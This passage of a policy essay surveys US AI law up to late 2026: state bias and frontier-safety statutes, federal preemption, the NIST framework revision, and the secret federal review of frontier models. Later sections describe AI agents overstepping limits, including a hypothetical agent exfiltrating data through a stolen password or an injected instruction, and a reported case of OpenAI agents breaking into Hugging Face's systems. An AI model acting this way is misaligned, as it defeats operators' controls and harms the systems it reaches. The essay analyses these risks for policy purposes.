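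The best argument for Colorado's version is that it gave companies a reason to look for bias, which fear of lawsuits otherwise discourages. Under the 2024 act, a company could use the defence only if it had looked for bias. Testing a system to find or prevent discrimination did not count as discrimination, and assessments collected by the attorney general were exempt from public records requests. New York City's audit law offers no such protection.

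A legal defence is reasonable if it requires a company to find the problem, report it and fix it, including for the people already harmed. Adopting a framework should not be enough to excuse a company. Colorado's act came closer to the first kind of defence, but it lacked a remedy for past applicants.

Colorado's new law neither requires nor rewards testing. It states that complying with it does not excuse a company from any other law. Enforcement may also be light. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time employee. Until 2030, companies will usually get 60 days to fix a violation before the state sues, as the Denver chamber requested in 2024.

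### California and New York: binding companies to their own frameworks

Colorado and Texas tied legal protection to frameworks written by outside bodies. California and New York made legal duties out of parts of the safety frameworks that AI companies had already begun writing for themselves.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the same threshold as in President Biden's rescinded executive order. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The law addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve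 weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime carried out without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control.

A large developer must write a framework, publish it and comply with it. The framework has to describe, among other things, how the company:

- sets and assesses thresholds for dangerous capabilities;
- reduces the risks and decides whether to release a model;
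- uses outside assessors;
- protects unreleased model weights;
- manages the risk from models it uses only in-house.

The company must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days. If there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, it must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a materially false statement about how the company follows its framework.

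The company still decides how safe its models must be. Suppose a developer's framework requires filters that block 99% of harmful requests for a model as capable as its newest one, but its filters block only 95%. If the company releases the model, it breaks state law as well as its promise. But it can lower the promise to 90%, publish the new version with its reasons within 30 days, and then release the model lawfully.

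California now requires developers to publicly justify any material change to their frameworks. This is a useful requirement, since Google DeepMind weakened the wording of a threshold in 2025 without a public justification. But it would not have prevented Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its commitment to pause unilaterally. The act also sets no minimum standard for frameworks, so a developer that promises little can comply easily. The vagueness that SaferAI's researchers found in company frameworks therefore matters even more once a court has to interpret them.

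The fine is also small for the companies involved. For a firm worth $10 billion, $1 million is 0.01% of its value. Bad press, or a judge's finding that the company misled the public about safety, may be a stronger deterrent.

The New York legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version would have forbidden a large developer to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In July, Ferraro and Saber expected the act to be the first US law to impose safety standards on frontier models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, after legislators had agreed to amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the act close to California's. AI Law Tracker lists its start date as 1 January 2027.

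Developers in New York will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, much less time than in California. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The state will also have an office to oversee developers within its Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. As in California, developers will set their own thresholds.

The deleted prohibition was the only provision in the four laws that would have let a regulator judge whether a frontier company's limit was acceptable, rather than whether the company followed it. The prohibition would have been hard to apply, because "unreasonable" raises the same difficulty as NIST's "catastrophic risks are present". Courts decide what is unreasonable in other fields, but usually after an accident.

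Neither frontier law covers discrimination, so a company could have to publish a detailed account of its pathogen tests but nothing about its tests for bias. If 500 employers used hiring tools built on one biased model and 60,000 women lost interviews as a result, the model's developer would have no duty under California's SB 53 to report it.

### Federal attempts to override the states

In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing many AI laws for ten years. Governor Abbott signed the Texas act while that proposal was pending, saying in a message from his office that it was unclear what the final federal law would say. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the ban.

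President Trump then issued an executive order in December 2025 telling the US attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws. According to Mondaq's summary, he argues that rules against algorithmic discrimination threaten American competitiveness and impose "race- and sex-conscious mandates" on developers. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so the administration needs a court to strike the law down or Congress to override it.

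Colorado has been affected most directly. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that the state's attorney general agreed to suspend enforcement of the 2024 act during xAI's lawsuit, and that a federal court blocked enforcement on 27 April 2026. Mondaq describes the federal government's request to join that suit as the first of its kind against a state AI law. The dispute has continued even though the act has been replaced. In October, Jones Walker reported that companies still have to comply with the replacement from 1 January 2027, but that the court may decide when the state can begin to enforce it.

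The president's objection applies less to the Texas act because it punishes discrimination only when it is intentional. The frontier laws contain no discrimination rules, but critics could still complain that developers should not face different rules in every state. New York weakened that complaint by bringing its text closer to California's. California also lets developers meet its incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal standard, if the state has approved one. In late 2026 Congress was still considering proposals that would replace some state laws with a federal one.

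## The order to remove diversity, misinformation and climate change from the framework

President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws repeated an objection to discrimination rules that the White House had already raised with NIST. In its AI Action Plan, a set of proposals for federal agencies published on 23 July 2025, the White House told NIST to revise the AI RMF to "eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change". NIST was still working on the revision in late 2026.

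### The administration's reasons

Three officials wrote the plan: Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office; David Sacks, the president's special adviser on AI; and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state. *Trump's Plan for AI*, by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre on technology and security, names them and notes that the plan consists of proposals that federal agencies can carry out themselves.

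The *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025, archived in AGORA) puts the instruction to NIST in its section on free speech and American values, apart from the section on cutting red tape. The plan's reasoning is that government policy must not interfere with free expression in AI, and that AI bought by the government should reflect "truth rather than social engineering agendas". Its next proposal would limit federal contracts for the most advanced language models to developers whose systems are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias".

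President Trump signed an order on such contracts the same day, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. A later White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), describes the order's purpose as keeping the government from using models that include "ideological biases or social agendas".

These reasons fit a chatbot better than the AI RMF, which tells organisations how to manage risk and does not prescribe any model's answers. The plan does not identify a passage of the framework that restricted anyone's speech. The best argument for the instruction is that companies copy NIST's vocabulary, so a framework that treats equity as part of fairness might indirectly encourage developers to adjust a model's output for political reasons.

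The administration later developed that argument. In the December 2025 order, published in the Federal Register (2025), Trump wrote that Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination "may even force AI models to produce false results". In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers from deceptive business practices, proposed a policy on AI accuracy based on similar reasoning. According to Truthout's *Trump's Federal Trade Commission Is Threatening to Punish Big Tech* (2026), which is hostile to the proposal, the FTC warned that developers might distort a model's answers to correct what they see as "historical injustices", or because state laws require it in the name of "so-called equity". A company that did not clearly disclose this could face legal action.

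Whether avoiding discrimination makes a model less accurate depends on the case. The hypothetical hiring software marked people down for career gaps. A version that ignored the gaps found equally good recruits and selected 250 women instead of 180, so it reduced the disparity without producing anything false. But in the example of a job whose required licence fewer women held, the software could reach the four-fifths ratio only by treating qualified men and women differently. The administration's complaint has some merit in that case, although Title VII already lets an employer defend a requirement that the job needs.

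The FTC's proposal also drew an objection based on free speech, which was the administration's own reason for revising the framework. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a non-partisan free-speech group, told the commission that the First Amendment protects developers' choices about how to train their models. Its legislative counsel, John Coleman, said the FTC assumed there is one "best output" and one set of user expectations.

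### The civil-rights reply

The National Fair Housing Alliance, which had organised the joint letter to NIST in 2021, led two more letters to federal agencies in 2026. Both asked the government to write civil-rights tests into its newer AI documents, nearly the opposite of the Action Plan's instruction. Neither was about the AI RMF's wording.

The first letter went to CAISI, NIST's unit for testing frontier models, which was preparing voluntary guidance on how to evaluate language models. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Civil Rights Standards are Mandatory in a Federal AI Policy* describes that guidance as "rife with omission of civil rights principles". The Center for Democracy and Technology, the Center for AI and Digital Policy and the Latino civil-rights group UnidosUS joined the letter. The groups wanted evaluators to test explicitly for disparate treatment and disparate impact,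 and they wanted incentives for benchmarks in particular fields, starting with housing, lending, criminal justice, child welfare, education and employment.

Their main argument was that a rigorous test of a narrow ability gives a buyer false confidence. Suppose a state agency tests a chatbot that answers questions about housing benefits, and it gets 95% of the answers right. If 90% of the questions are in standard English and it answers 97% of those correctly, it gets only 77% of the rest right. People who write in a dialect or a second language would receive a wrong answer almost eight times as often, and the overall score would not show it. This technical reason for testing by group does not depend on any view about diversity policy, and it fits the administration's stated aim of accuracy.

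The alliance's second letter, which the ACLU and the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights also joined, went to the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the federal government. That agency had drafted a contract clause requiring AI tools to be free of what it called ideology, including diversity, equity and inclusion. The letter made four requests:

- replace permission to use AI for "any lawful government purpose" with a list of prohibited uses and protections for safety guardrails;
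- drop the clause on ideology and require compliance with civil-rights law instead;
- strengthen the limits on using government data for training, protect demographic data, and require bias audits;
- assess whether government AI could spill over into private surveillance, make contractors certify that they will not repurpose it that way, and give public notice when AI monitors individuals.

The alliance called the clause on ideology "technically unenforceable" and warned that it could produce models that break anti-discrimination law. For example, a contractor might stop fixing a model that works badly for one group because the fix could look like ideology. The danger is plausible because there is no agreed test for telling such a fix from ideology. One advantage of the proposed replacement is that courts have decades of experience with discrimination claims, though, as the licence example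 shows, they still have to judge each employer's reasons.

### What the instruction reaches in version 1.0

The White House asked NIST to remove references to diversity, misinformation and climate change from the AI RMF. There may be nothing to remove on misinformation since, according to CSET, the framework does not specifically mention misinformation or disinformation. The Generative AI Profile does, since information integrity is one of its 12 risks, but the White House named only the framework in its request.

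The framework has passages about "sustainability", "the planet" and the energy that computing uses, which readers could take as references to climate change or to something broader. References to diversity, equity and inclusion are the easiest to find, as the table shows.

| Passage in version 1.0 | Does the instruction reach it? |
|---|---|
| GOVERN 3, on prioritising "workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility" | Yes, directly |
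| GOVERN 3.1, on having a diverse team inform decisions | In part. NIST could delete "demographics" and keep disciplines, experience and expertise |
| GOVERN 3.2, on the roles of people who oversee AI | No, but it would need a new heading if GOVERN 3 went |
| MAP 1.2, on "demographic diversity" among the people who study a system's context | Yes, for that phrase |
| Section 3.7, where fairness includes "concerns for equality and equity" | Yes, for the word "equity" |
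| MEASURE 2.11, on evaluating fairness and bias | No |
| MEASURE 2.12, on environmental impact and sustainability | Only if this counts as climate change |
| The sentence on halting work when catastrophic risks are present | No |

A narrow revision would therefore change a few of the 72 subcategories and leave most of the method unchanged. NIST could remove the word "equity" from section 3.7 without changing the sentence's meaning much, because its *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) also explains fairness in terms of "harmful bias and discrimination". NIST could also keep its warning that balanced predictions may still fail people with disabilities.

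A broad revision would also change the executive summary, where NIST says that responsible AI should be "equitable" and warns that uncontrolled systems can worsen "inequitable" outcomes. It could also delete the definition of sustainability, which NIST takes from a document by two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC. That would be hard to reconcile with NIST's promise to align the framework with international standards.

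The 2020 act that created the framework requires common definitions for fairness and bias, among other properties, and the White House cannot repeal it. NIST could shorten its discussion of bias but could not drop the subject without another act of Congress, so MEASURE 2.11 is fairly safe from removal.

Even a narrow revision could weaken bias testing indirectly. Under NIST's MEASURE 2.11, organisations evaluate fairness and bias "as identified in the map function", so the team that maps the context decides what the testers will look for. The ACLU described to NIST hospital software that used past spending as a measure of need, a flaw that a more varied team might have noticed. If the mapping team misses such a problem, the testers may miss it too.

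The loss would be smaller if organisations kept seeking that knowledge in other ways. Demographic diversity is only a rough guide to what a team knows, and in MAP 1.2 NIST also asks for varied professional and user experience. Consulting the people a system affects might do more than changing who is on staff, and the instruction does not change the subcategories on outside feedback. NIST says that diverse teams share ideas more openly and so find more problems, but it cites no evidence in that passage. Supporters of bias testing could do without the wording on workforce diversity more easily than any other part of the framework.

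### The state of the revision

NIST has been revising the framework for much longer than a few deletions would need. In June 2026 NIST's main page on the AI RMF listed the framework as "being revised", and in August the online edition still carried a notice that a revised version was "in progress". On 30 September NIST updated the page of the programme responsible for the framework, without announcing a new edition. NIST's pages list no "AI RMF 2.0", although some vendors' websites describe one as published. Version 1.0 therefore remained the current text in December 2026, more than 16 months after the instruction.

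By comparison, NIST wrote all of version 1.0 in 18 months, working with more than 240 organisations and publishing two drafts for comment. Its pages that mention the revision include no draft, timetable or list of changes. The delay may mean that NIST is planning broader changes, or only that it has more urgent work.

The version number should indicate how extensive the revision is. In the original framework, NIST promised to change the first number for major revisions and the decimal for minor ones, so deletions alone should produce version 1.1 and a rewritten framework version 2.0. It also promised a table recording the date and nature of every change, which would let civil-rights groups check the revision without comparing the two documents line by line. NIST has not said whether the current revision counts as the formal review it promised to hold by 2028.

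Meanwhile, the revision is delaying updates to NIST's practical advice. NIST had planned to review comments on its Playbook of suggested actions and incorporate them twice a year. A notice on the Playbook's *Measure* page now says that NIST will update the Playbook only after it revises the framework. The delay also affects suggestions that have nothing to do with diversity or climate, so a compliance officer looking for current advice on testing a loan model has to use the old ones.

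### Less enforcement outside the framework

NIST's best answer to civil-rights critics was always that organisations must obey the law, whatever limits they choose for themselves. That answer depends on enforcement, and federal agencies have become much less willing to enforce the law against unintentional discrimination.

In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling agencies to make disparate-impact enforcement a low priority and to reassess pending cases that relied on it. He argued that the doctrine pushes employers to consider race to avoid lawsuits. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which investigates complaints under Title VII, then told its staff to close disparate-impact cases. In July 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency told bank examiners to stop looking for disparate impact in lending. In December the Justice Department removed the doctrine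 from its rules for organisations that receive federal money.

An executive order cannot change a statute, and Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, so a woman whom the hypothetical hiring software rejects can still sue. But she has lost a government investigator with the power to demand the employer's data, so it matters more that the AI RMF does not require the employer to tell her about the disparity.

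The revised framework might resemble the Department of Homeland Security's policy on its own use of AI, a new version of which took effect in September 2026. Officials removed or edited the wording on equity, underserved communities and sustainability but kept most of the policy's substance, according to FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*. They also kept a ban on improper large-scale surveillance and on improper predictions of people's emotions or future behaviour. EPIC had asked NIST in 2022 to condemn emotion recognition, and on this point the department's policy is stricter than the AI RMF.

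Civil-liberties groups are more worried that the department's chief AI officer may waive any requirement, including the bans, as long as the waiver is consistent with law and government-wide policy. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy and Technology objected that the officer can do this without independent review by the privacy or civil-rights offices, and without telling Congress or the public. The department has also reduced the role of its chief privacy officer, who used to ensure that AI "does not erode" privacy protections and now ensures only that it "complies" with them.

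The waiver power is a larger change than the edited wording. Immigration and Customs Enforcement, part of the department, awarded a $125 million contract in September for services that would let it monitor a million people. The agency told FedScoop that it would check any AI used under the contract against the policy. If the check found a conflict, one official could waive the requirement.

In early December the Education Department withdrew more than 100 guidance documents, including one from 2024 on how AI in schools could lead to discrimination. The Biden administration had used it to describe situations the department's civil-rights office might investigate, such as grading software that gave worse feedback to pupils who were learning English or had special educational needs, or a translation app that gave families incorrect translations.

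Education Week reported the administration's reasons. The department called the scenarios "highly speculative", said that not all of them came from real complaints, and blamed "agenda-driven activists" for the views behind them. It also said the document seemed "contrived to frighten schools away" from the technology. Some of this criticism is fair, because invented scenarios can make a risk look more common than it is, and a school that reads only about failures may reject a useful tool.

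But the scenarios could be useful even if they did not come from complaints. Punya Mishra, a professor at Arizona State University who studies bias in AI, told Education Week that research supports some of them, including those on grading. Pupils and parents may never learn that software affected a grade, so a shortage of complaints is weak evidence that nothing went wrong. The department says its civil-rights office will help if problems arise, but that office has lost many of its staff and most of its regional branches, and the administration is moving most of its work to the Justice Department.

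Withdrawing the guidance left civil-rights law unchanged, so schools have the same legal duties as before but less explanation of how those duties apply to AI. They will have to work out more for themselves, like the hypothetical bank, which has fewer federal instructions on credit models than it had in 2023.

### From "safety" to "super intelligence"

The government has also renamed most of the bodies that work on AI. In June 2025 the Commerce Department turned NIST's AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which in autumn 2026 became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Companies, universities and others advise the center through a group that the Action Plan called the NIST AI Consortium. It is now the NIST SI Consortium, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

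The latest change of name came on 29 September 2026, when the White House's executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026) told agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in their official communications and policy documents, as far as the law permits. Trump argues in the order that the old name no longer describes what the technology can do. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, which includes the full text, says the change also aims to improve public opinion of AI, at a time when 71% of people in one poll wanted stricter guardrails.

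For now, the order changes only the name and keeps the 2020 act's definition of AI, so a loan-scoring model counts as super intelligence. Researchers had long used "superintelligence" for a system that surpasses human abilities, which may not exist yet. NASA staff warned their managers that the new usage would confuse the public, according to Space.com's *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself*. They are not allowed to explain it by writing "formerly known as AI". Frontier-safety critics have a similar problem, because people could now mistake a warning about superintelligence for one about grading software.

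The order could affect the revised AI RMF more visibly than the Action Plan does. Agencies do not have to alter historical documents, so version 1.0 can keep its title. A revised edition would be a new policy document, and NIST would presumably have to call its subject super intelligence throughout. That would change hundreds of words and make the few deletions about diversity much harder to spot. NIST therefore has good reason to keep its promised table of changes. A new title might also cause confusion in Texas, whose AI law names NIST's Generative AI Profile. The law accepts other recognised frameworks too, so companies would probably not lose their defence.

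The definition may change. Trump gave his science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition of super intelligence that reflects the technology's growing abilities, though only Congress could put it into the statute. If Congress limited the definition to the most capable systems, federal AI policy might no longer cover the simple scoring tools that lenders and employers use. That would give civil-rights groups more reason to worry than the name does.

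### New work under the new names

CAISI kept working on dangerous AI after it dropped "safety" from its name. The Action Plan gave it a part in several projects that frontier-safety researchers had wanted. It was to evaluate frontier models for national-security risks, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, and support research on understanding and controlling AI. It was also to check Chinese models for censorship and agreement with the Chinese Communist Party, which reflects the administration's concern with political bias.

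The clearest result so far concerns loss of control, which NIST had left out of both its Generative AI Profile and its 2024 draft on misuse. On 16 October 2026 NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) explains that the central term, "SI control incident", covers cases in which agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's rules, controls or security measures. A "near-miss" is an event that fell short of this but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of it.

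Suppose a company asks an AI agent to repair software, and the agent finds a badly protected password and uses it to send data to an outside server. If the company had forbidden this, it is a control incident. If the agent did so because an attacker had hidden an instruction in a web page, the agencies would treat the action as instructed and the attack as the main cause. The earlier draft on misuse dealt with harm that people cause deliberately, so the new practices address much of what it left out.

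The agencies advise developers to assume that agents will frequently find and exploit weaknesses. Developers should give agents only the access they need, restrict their network connections, and be able to stop them quickly. They should assess the risks before a training run or test, and start or resume it only when their leaders are satisfied. This lets each company decide how much risk to accept, as the AI RMF does. Companies should also notify the government of an incident and confirm that they have contained the incident before agents return to work.

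In 2024, NIST set aside some dangers of advanced AI as "speculative" and gave far more attention to bias, which it treated as a harm already happening. That position has since partly reversed. By late 2026, NIST was publishing detailed advice on agents that escape their limits, while another federal department was dismissing AI bias in schools as speculative. The advice on agents is well grounded, since CAISI based it partly on its own testing of frontier models, but the evidence on bias has not weakened since 2024.

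NIST's next project may leave some room for both fairness and frontier-safety concerns. After a workshop with more than 400 participants, the agency plans to update its main guide to handling computer-security incidents, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. It is considering a second part on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that cause harm even when a system is technically secure. That part could cover a benefits chatbot that gives wrong answers mainly to people who write in a second language. The published plans mention incorrect outputs and unsafe decisions, but not discrimination.

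## The voluntary federal review of frontier models in 2026

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which developers could let the government examine frontier models before release. The agencies finished the framework on time and kept it secret.

### What Executive Order 14409 set up

Trump had planned to sign a stronger version of the order on 21 May. He rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns, according to the lobbying firm BGR's analysis, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Some officials had publicly compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", referring to the US agency that must approve new medicines before companies can sell them. The May draft and the final order both rule out mandatory approval of this kind,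 according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*.

The text, which is in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), would take a new model through four steps:

1. Agencies build a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities", meaning roughly how good a model is at finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence agency, consults other officials and decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
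2. A developer asks the government whether a model it is still working on qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days, under conditions that protect its trade secrets.
4. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners", who receive the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The developer can then release the model to everyone, whatever the government found. The order states that nothing in this section authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

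The order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, though news reports often describe them as a wait before public release. If a developer handed over a model on 1 September, its partners could have it by 1 October and the public some time later. The order sets no length for the partners' head start.

The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) led this work, and the order gave NIST only a consulting role. NIST already had access to frontier models through agreements between its testing unit, CAISI, and developers. Under the first two, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give NIST access to major new models before and after their public release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). TechTarget's *News brief* reported that CAISI later arranged to examine models from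 Google, Microsoft and xAI before release, which brought the number of developers to five.

The agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI have two advantages over the order's review. They apply to major new models whether or not those models are good at hacking, and they let testers return to a model after release, when attackers may have found new ways to misuse it. But the Congressional Research Service notes that the agreements did not provide for any public account of the testing and did not include every frontier developer. The order does not explain how the agreements fit with the new review.

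### Reasons to join and reasons to stay out

Joining delays a developer's release. If two rivals finish similar models on the same day and only one submits its model for review, the other can start selling up to 30 days earlier, and earlier still if the partners' head start is long. Where developers release new models every couple of months, a 30-day delay could take up half the time before the next release.

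Ten days after the order, developers gained a reason to cooperate. On 12 June the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent Anthropic a directive that led it to suspend worldwide access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, within ninety minutes. This account comes from *Complaint* (2026), filed in a lawsuit by Protect Democracy, a non-profit that says it aims to prevent authoritarian government in the United States. The complaint adds that the bureau relied on an export-control power that the government had never used to control access to an AI model. The government first restored access to Mythos 5 for a few trusted partners, then lifted all the controls on 30 June.

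The order gave the government no power to hold a model back, but the government had just used a different power to take two models off the market. A company deciding whether to submit its next model could hardly ignore that. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress consider how the directive would affect companies' compliance.

Law firms also doubted that the review would remain optional in practice. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the order as "voluntary in form" but notes how much lasting machinery it creates. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) says the order could become a foundation for fuller federal oversight and advises developers to consider allowing for the 30 days in their launch schedules.

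OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had submitted its Astra model for review and called the process "productive", according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns about*. The public has to rely on companies' own statements about taking part, because neither developers nor the government has to publish the results of a review or even disclose that one took place.

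### The unpublished framework

On 3 August an unnamed White House official told reporters that the framework was complete but would not describe it. The official said the White House would not "broadcast" even unclassified material to everyone. The next day, officials briefed invited companies. Only participating companies would receive the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

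This was a practical problem for a voluntary scheme, since a company cannot sensibly volunteer for terms it has not seen. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reported that people in the industry expected some companies outside the briefing not to join for that reason. Officials also told the invited companies that they would hold a public event later that month to promote the framework.

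The secrecy also made the framework much harder to criticise than NIST's. Civil-rights groups and the Berkeley researchers could object to particular sentences in NIST's drafts and see whether the agency changed them. The Center for Democracy and Technology, which had fought over the wording of the EU's code, could only ask the White House to release this text. Its staffer Tim Harper told CBS News that the public "has a right to know" how the government interprets the law on these questions.

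Protect Democracy tried to get the text through the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records but exempts several kinds. It sent requests to four agencies on 7 August and sued them on 1 September. One of them, the Office of the National Cyber Director, had replied that it lacked the resources to answer within 20 days. The group argued that it could not wait for the usual timetable because each new model would be reviewed under rules that outsiders could not see.

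The order had created a clearinghouse, GOLD EAGLE, in which government and industry share information about weaknesses in software. It seemed to depend on a 2015 law that shields companies from liability for sharing such information, and that protection was due to lapse on 30 September unless Congress extended it. Legislators would have to vote on the extension without having seen the programme's terms.

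In September the two sides agreed on a narrower request, but the government then declined to produce key documents, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported. The government withheld all 30 records it had found, totaling 60 pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), which summarizes the government's letter of 30 October.

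| Withheld records | Pages | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July | 7 | National security; a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information; confidential advice within government |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security, dated 24 May, which the government cites as the record on its legal authority | 7 | Confidential advice within government |
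| 28 emails and letters telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access to a model | 46 | National security; the 2015 law; confidential business information |

The government mainly argued that disclosure could be expected to cause "grave damage to national security". This is plausible for the benchmark, because a hostile government could learn from a published threshold roughly what the NSA considers dangerous, and a developer could train a model to score just below it. The White House had already argued that tests of this kind could contain classified information, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*.

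But Protect Democracy asked for the framework's text, the terms of participation, the names of participants and the criteria for access, not the benchmark or the threshold. The national security exemption covers only classified information, and the official's remark in August implied that the framework was unclassified. The government may have classified it since, or the official may have spoken imprecisely. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's grounds in the documents it reviewed.

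### Frontier-safety objections

Frontier-safety critics have little reason to think the review could prevent a catastrophe, because the order uses cyber capability as the only test of whether a model is covered. The model in the earlier example, which gives some help to a person trying to make a pathogen, would fall outside the review if it were poor at hacking. So would a model that deceives its operators but has no special skill at attacking computers.

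A threshold for hacking would probably catch most general-purpose models that might be dangerous in other ways, because the strongest models tend to be strong at everything. But including a model in the review does not mean that anyone will test it for those other dangers. The order does not forbid the government from using its 30 days to ask about pathogens or deception, but outsiders cannot tell whether the government does so.

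The Congressional Research Service sees the order as part of a move from AI safety, such as making systems pursue human values, to AI security, such as defending against cyberattacks. It also says the voluntary design could leave gaps if major developers decline to join, the agencies define covered models too narrowly, or the review is too short to reveal the risks.

Some evidence suggests that the definition is narrow. Semafor's *View* reports that people familiar with the plan told Politico it would cover only the top products of US developers. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), an article for Protect Democracy, describes the plan as a review of models whose developers do not release their code. If that description is right, the review omits the open models that the Berkeley group warned about in 2024.

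Critics also object that the order does not let the government stop a release. Under the order, as under NIST's guidance, the developer makes the final decision. Suppose the NSA's testers concluded on day 20 that a model could help an amateur shut down a hospital's computers. They could tell the developer and help trusted partners prepare, but the order would not prevent the developer from releasing the model on day 31. The government might try an export-control directive, as it did with Anthropic, but it has not published any standard for when it would do that.

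The column in Semafor partly defends the review. It concedes that secret tests do not inspire confidence and that nobody approves medicines or cars this way. But it argues that no laboratory or agency can yet certify a model as safe, and that the review's real use is to give the government early knowledge of what is coming. This fits the order's text, which is mostly about cyber defence. The review may serve that purpose well, but that would leave no federal scheme doing what frontier-safety critics had in mind.

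### Civil-liberties objections

Civil-liberties groups worry more about how the government uses its power to grant access than about which dangers it tests for. They suspect that officials could favour some companies over others without outsiders being able to detect it.

Early access is valuable. If a new model is very good at finding flaws in banking software, a bank that is a trusted partner has a month to find and repair its weaknesses before criminals can use the model. A competitor that is not a partner gets the model on the same day as the criminals, and its customers have no way of knowing whether their bank had early access. Protect Democracy's complaint raises the possibility that the government chooses partners, or even countries, because of "undue influence, favoritism, or other concerning criteria".

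The group also points to the administration's record, which Allen writes includes using regulatory power to set companies against one another and retaliating against AI companies that refused to allow certain uses of their technology. This is a reason for suspicion, but it does not prove that officials have chosen any trusted partner improperly. Because the criteria are unpublished, the suspicion is impossible to confirm and just as hard for an honest official to refute.

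The government's letter says that the lists of trusted partners come from confidential customer lists submitted for national-security purposes. If AI companies supplied the names, officials may have had less discretion than critics fear, but the selection could also be unfair in a different way, because the partners would be organisations that already buy from the leading developers. A volunteer who maintains free software that thousands of hospitals depend on might not be on any customer list, and Protect Democracy notes that open-source developers seem to have no way to become trusted partners.

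The government could answer much of this objection without naming any customer or revealing what the NSA tests for. It could publish its criteria for choosing partners, how many it has accepted and refused, and a way to apply.

Some opponents of regulation share the concern about secrecy. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was building a "de facto licensing regime" behind closed doors that could be more arbitrary and burdensome than anything under President Biden. Thierer presumably wants less government involvement and the frontier-safety critics want more, but publication would help both.

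### The incident practices of October 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test broke into Hugging Face's systems. Three months later, NIST, the NSA and CISA issued ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents. Unlike the review framework, this document is public. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* describes the document's main audience as organisations that train and test highly capable agents, particularly unreleased ones with reduced safeguards.

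The practices use "SI control incident" to mean significant uninstructed actions by an AI system that break an operator's limits. Federal law already defines a cybersecurity incident, in which the target is a computer system or its information. In a control incident, the National Law Review explains, the AI system is the source of the problem and may not have attacked any computer. For example, an agent can cause one by making an unauthorised payment or contacting an outsider without permission.

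The limits can be implicit as well as explicit, so a company cannot excuse an agent's behaviour by showing that no written rule forbade it. The word "significant" gives companies more discretion. Few people would call it an incident if an agent booking a business trip spent $40 on a better seat without permission, but nearly everyone would if it moved $40,000 to a stranger's account. The company has to set the threshold between these cases and may be tempted to set it high.

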